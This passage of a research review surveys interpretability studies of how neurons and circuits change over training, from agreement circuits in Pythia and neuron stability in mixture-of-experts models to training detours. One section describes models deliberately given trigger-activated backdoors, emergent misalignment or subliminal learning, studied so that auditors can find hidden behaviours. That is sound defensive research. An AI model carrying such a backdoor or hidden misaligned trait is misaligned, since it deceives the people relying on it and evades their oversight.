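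Guth and colleagues say the strict version seems too restrictive to describe all trained networks, and they tested it on small images, not text. Universal neurons are also evidence against applying the strict version everywhere. If runs matched only up to a random rotation, no neuron should correlate much better with individual neurons in another run than with random rotations of those neurons, but about one in twenty GPT-2 neurons does.

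### A circuit that changes after the skill is learned

A model's skill can become stable long before the neurons that produce it do. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (Yao, Boguraev and colleagues, 2026) followed subject-verb agreement through the training of Pythia-1B and ten Pythia-410M models with different random seeds. A model got credit only if it continued both "The key to the cabinet" with "is" and "The keys to the cabinet" with "are".

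Judging by accuracy, the models did nearly all of their learning between steps 512 and 2,000, within the first 2% of training. At step 512, every model was right on less than 2% of the pairs. By step 2,000, Pythia-1B was right on 99.0% and the median smaller model on 96.9%. Accuracy then fell slightly, to 94.8% and 91.7% at the end of training.

To see what happened inside, Yao and colleagues ranked the neurons at the subject's position with RelP, the attribution method that Arora and colleagues used to find their agreement circuit. They then tested the top-ranked neurons in two ways, using the gap between the log probabilities of the two verbs, which equals the gap between their logits:

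necessity = (normal gap − gap with the neurons set to their averages) / normal gap

sufficiency = (normal gap − gap with the neurons' values copied from the other sentence) / (normal gap − the other sentence's gap)

A small circuit built for the final Pythia-1B shows how necessity and sufficiency are calculated. The gap was normally 3.48 for one sentence of each pair and −3.48 for the other. Averaging out the circuit lowered the gap from 3.48 to 0.76, a drop of 2.72, so its necessity was 2.72/3.48 = 78%. Copying in the circuit's values from the other sentence moved the gap from 3.48 to −2.29. That is 5.77 of the 6.96 separating the two sentences, so its sufficiency was 83%.

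For each checkpoint, Yao and colleagues estimated the smallest number of top-ranked neurons that reached 50% on both measures. In most of the smaller models, this number fell after the skill had stabilized, then leveled off about halfway through training. In two of them, it jumped back up when the training loss spiked. The number changed less steadily in Pythia-1B, with 42 neurons at step 8,000, 21 at step 18,000 and 41 at step 50,000. These figures are rough because Yao and colleagues tested only neuron counts that were powers of two and interpolated between them.

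Pythia-1B's final circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. This size doesn't show how far the circuit shrank, because Yao and colleagues chose and pruned the neurons partly by hand and made no similar circuit for an early checkpoint. The circuit also covers two positions in the sentence, while the counts of 42, 21 and 41 cover only the subject.

The circuit's membership was more stable than its size. All 21 neurons from step 18,000 had been among the 42 at step 8,000, 20 were among the 41 at step 50,000, and 18 were still in the circuit at the end of training. Two random sets of 21 and 42 neurons from this model would almost never share any. The measured overlap depends on the denominator, though. The 21 neurons shared by the sets from steps 8,000 and 18,000 are all of the smaller set but only half of the neurons in either set.

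The route that the information took changed the most. Early in training, two attention heads in layer 15 carried the subject's number to the position where the model predicts the verb. By step 18,000, a head in layer 13 had become the most important. None of the 11 models had the same top three heads at step 2,000 as at the end. Yao and colleagues traced the neurons' effects by changing a neuron while holding one head's input from the subject fixed, and found that many of the same neurons now acted through the new head. At the end of training, the subject neurons in the small circuit fired strongly on plural nouns and responded to singular nouns much as they did to words that aren't nouns. Recording only activations like these would not reveal the change of route.

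### Stable experts and shifting neurons

In mixture-of-experts models, researchers often track whole experts instead of neurons. Earlier work had reported that the router's choices settle early in pretraining. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, checked whether the neurons inside the experts settle too. They scored each neuron on texts from one domain, such as mathematics or medicine:

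importance = √(sum over tokens of (routing weight × activation)²) × length of output vector

The routing weight is the weight the router gives the neuron's expert on that token, and is zero if the router doesn't select that expert. Including the length of the output vector keeps arbitrary differences in scale from affecting the score. An expert's importance is the sum of its neurons' scores.

They then compared rankings at successive checkpoints with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if the two orders are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated.

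| Model and stage | Median correlation, neurons | Median correlation, experts |
|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, pretraining | 0.939 | 0.990 |
| OpenMoE, pretraining | 0.842 | 0.916 |
| OLMoE, first supervised finetuning | 0.972 | 0.989 |
| Instella, first supervised finetuning | 0.853 | 0.915 |

Small changes between neighboring checkpoints added up. The correlation for neurons between the first and last pretraining checkpoints was only 0.337 in OLMoE and 0.450 in OpenMoE.

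An expert's total importance will look steadier than the importances of its neurons. If the neurons in one expert go from importances of 6, 3 and 1 to 1, 3 and 6, the total stays at 10 even though the most and least important neurons have swapped ranks. If a thousand similar neurons changed independently, the relative change in their total would be about 32 times smaller than in a typical neuron. The gap between the two columns is therefore expected, and doesn't show that experts are a more natural unit than neurons.

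The largest changes in the neurons were mostly repeatable, however. Among the top 1% of changes in OLMoE, 89% went in the same direction when Zhou and colleagues measured them on different texts, compared with 50% expected by chance. They also picked out training intervals in which at most 5% of the routing load had moved between experts but the neuron ranking had changed considerably. On new texts, 209 of 240 such intervals in OLMoE and 22 of 27 in OpenMoE met both conditions again. Neurons were therefore gaining and losing importance inside experts that the router was using much as before.

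A change in a neuron's importance isn't necessarily a change in its function, since the neuron can fire more often on the same kind of text. But such a change does limit what one can infer from another of their results. By 20 billion tokens, texts from one domain already shared far more of their most important neurons with each other than with texts from other domains, and this remained true. The network was therefore using different sets of neurons for different domains early on, even though the most important neurons kept changing.

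### What finetuning adds

The rankings in OLMoE and Instella hardly changed after supervised finetuning, even though training on human or automated preferences followed. Median correlations were above 0.997 for both neurons and experts. Developers usually use far less data in these later stages than in pretraining, so the intervals between checkpoints don't represent equal amounts of learning. Finetuned models therefore inherit most of their neuron rankings, but this doesn't establish that finetuning is less able than pretraining to change them.

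Shone and Dunlap studied how finetuning changes individual neurons by comparing each neuron in a finetuned model with the same neuron in the base model. Finetuning starts from the base model's weights and keeps every neuron's index, so the neurons don't need to be matched first. Their test cases were models that researchers had deliberately given a fault. Some had a backdoor that a trigger activates. Others showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behavior leads to bad behavior in unrelated situations, or subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's seemingly unrelated outputs.

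They found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. For example, a backdoor could make an existing neuron fire on the trigger while barely changing the neuron's output vector. An analyst who knows what a neuron does in the base model can therefore use that knowledge to interpret what finetuning changed. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons helped an auditor find hidden behaviors in finetuned models.

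Some reuse is likely in any short finetuning run, since the weights don't have time to move far. Comparing neurons after finetuning runs of increasing length would show whether reuse persists when training is long enough for new functions to form.

### Does the change in the neurons cause the learning?

Many statistics move together during training, so a neuron that changes as a skill appears may be unrelated to that skill. Comparing many runs helps, because some learn the skill sooner than others. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, trained 40 copies of a small transformer to add numbers modulo 113. They tracked 14 statistics of each network's weights as a whole, such as their average size and spread, and used a statistical model to sort the checkpoints into a few typical states.

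The runs that learned the general rule soonest went directly from the starting state to the final one, with a drop of 1.68 standard deviations in the overall size of the weights. Runs whose first drop was smaller (0.59) or larger (2.08) passed through other states and took longer. Hu and colleagues call a state a *detour* if some runs skip it and time spent in it is correlated with slower learning. The correlation doesn't show that detours slow learning, since whatever slowed a run could also have sent it through the detour.

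Follow-up experiments that changed the training itself gave better evidence that unstable training causes the detours. All 40 copies of an ordinary image network had passed through the same states, but removing batch normalization and the skip connections between layers made their paths diverge. On the arithmetic task, making training more stable removed detours. These results don't show that the size of the weights causes the delay, because normalization also changes many other things. Averages over a whole network also can't identify the neurons responsible.

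The same problem arises with the neuron that Cammarata describes as growing from "iy" to "diy" to "do it yourself". Checkpoints can confirm that the patterns appeared in this order, but the third might have appeared without the second. A direct test would be to retrain the model on text with every "diy" removed, match its neurons to the original's, and check whether the closest match still learns to detect "do it yourself". Reruns with "diy" left in would be needed first, because many neurons have no close match in another run even on the same data.
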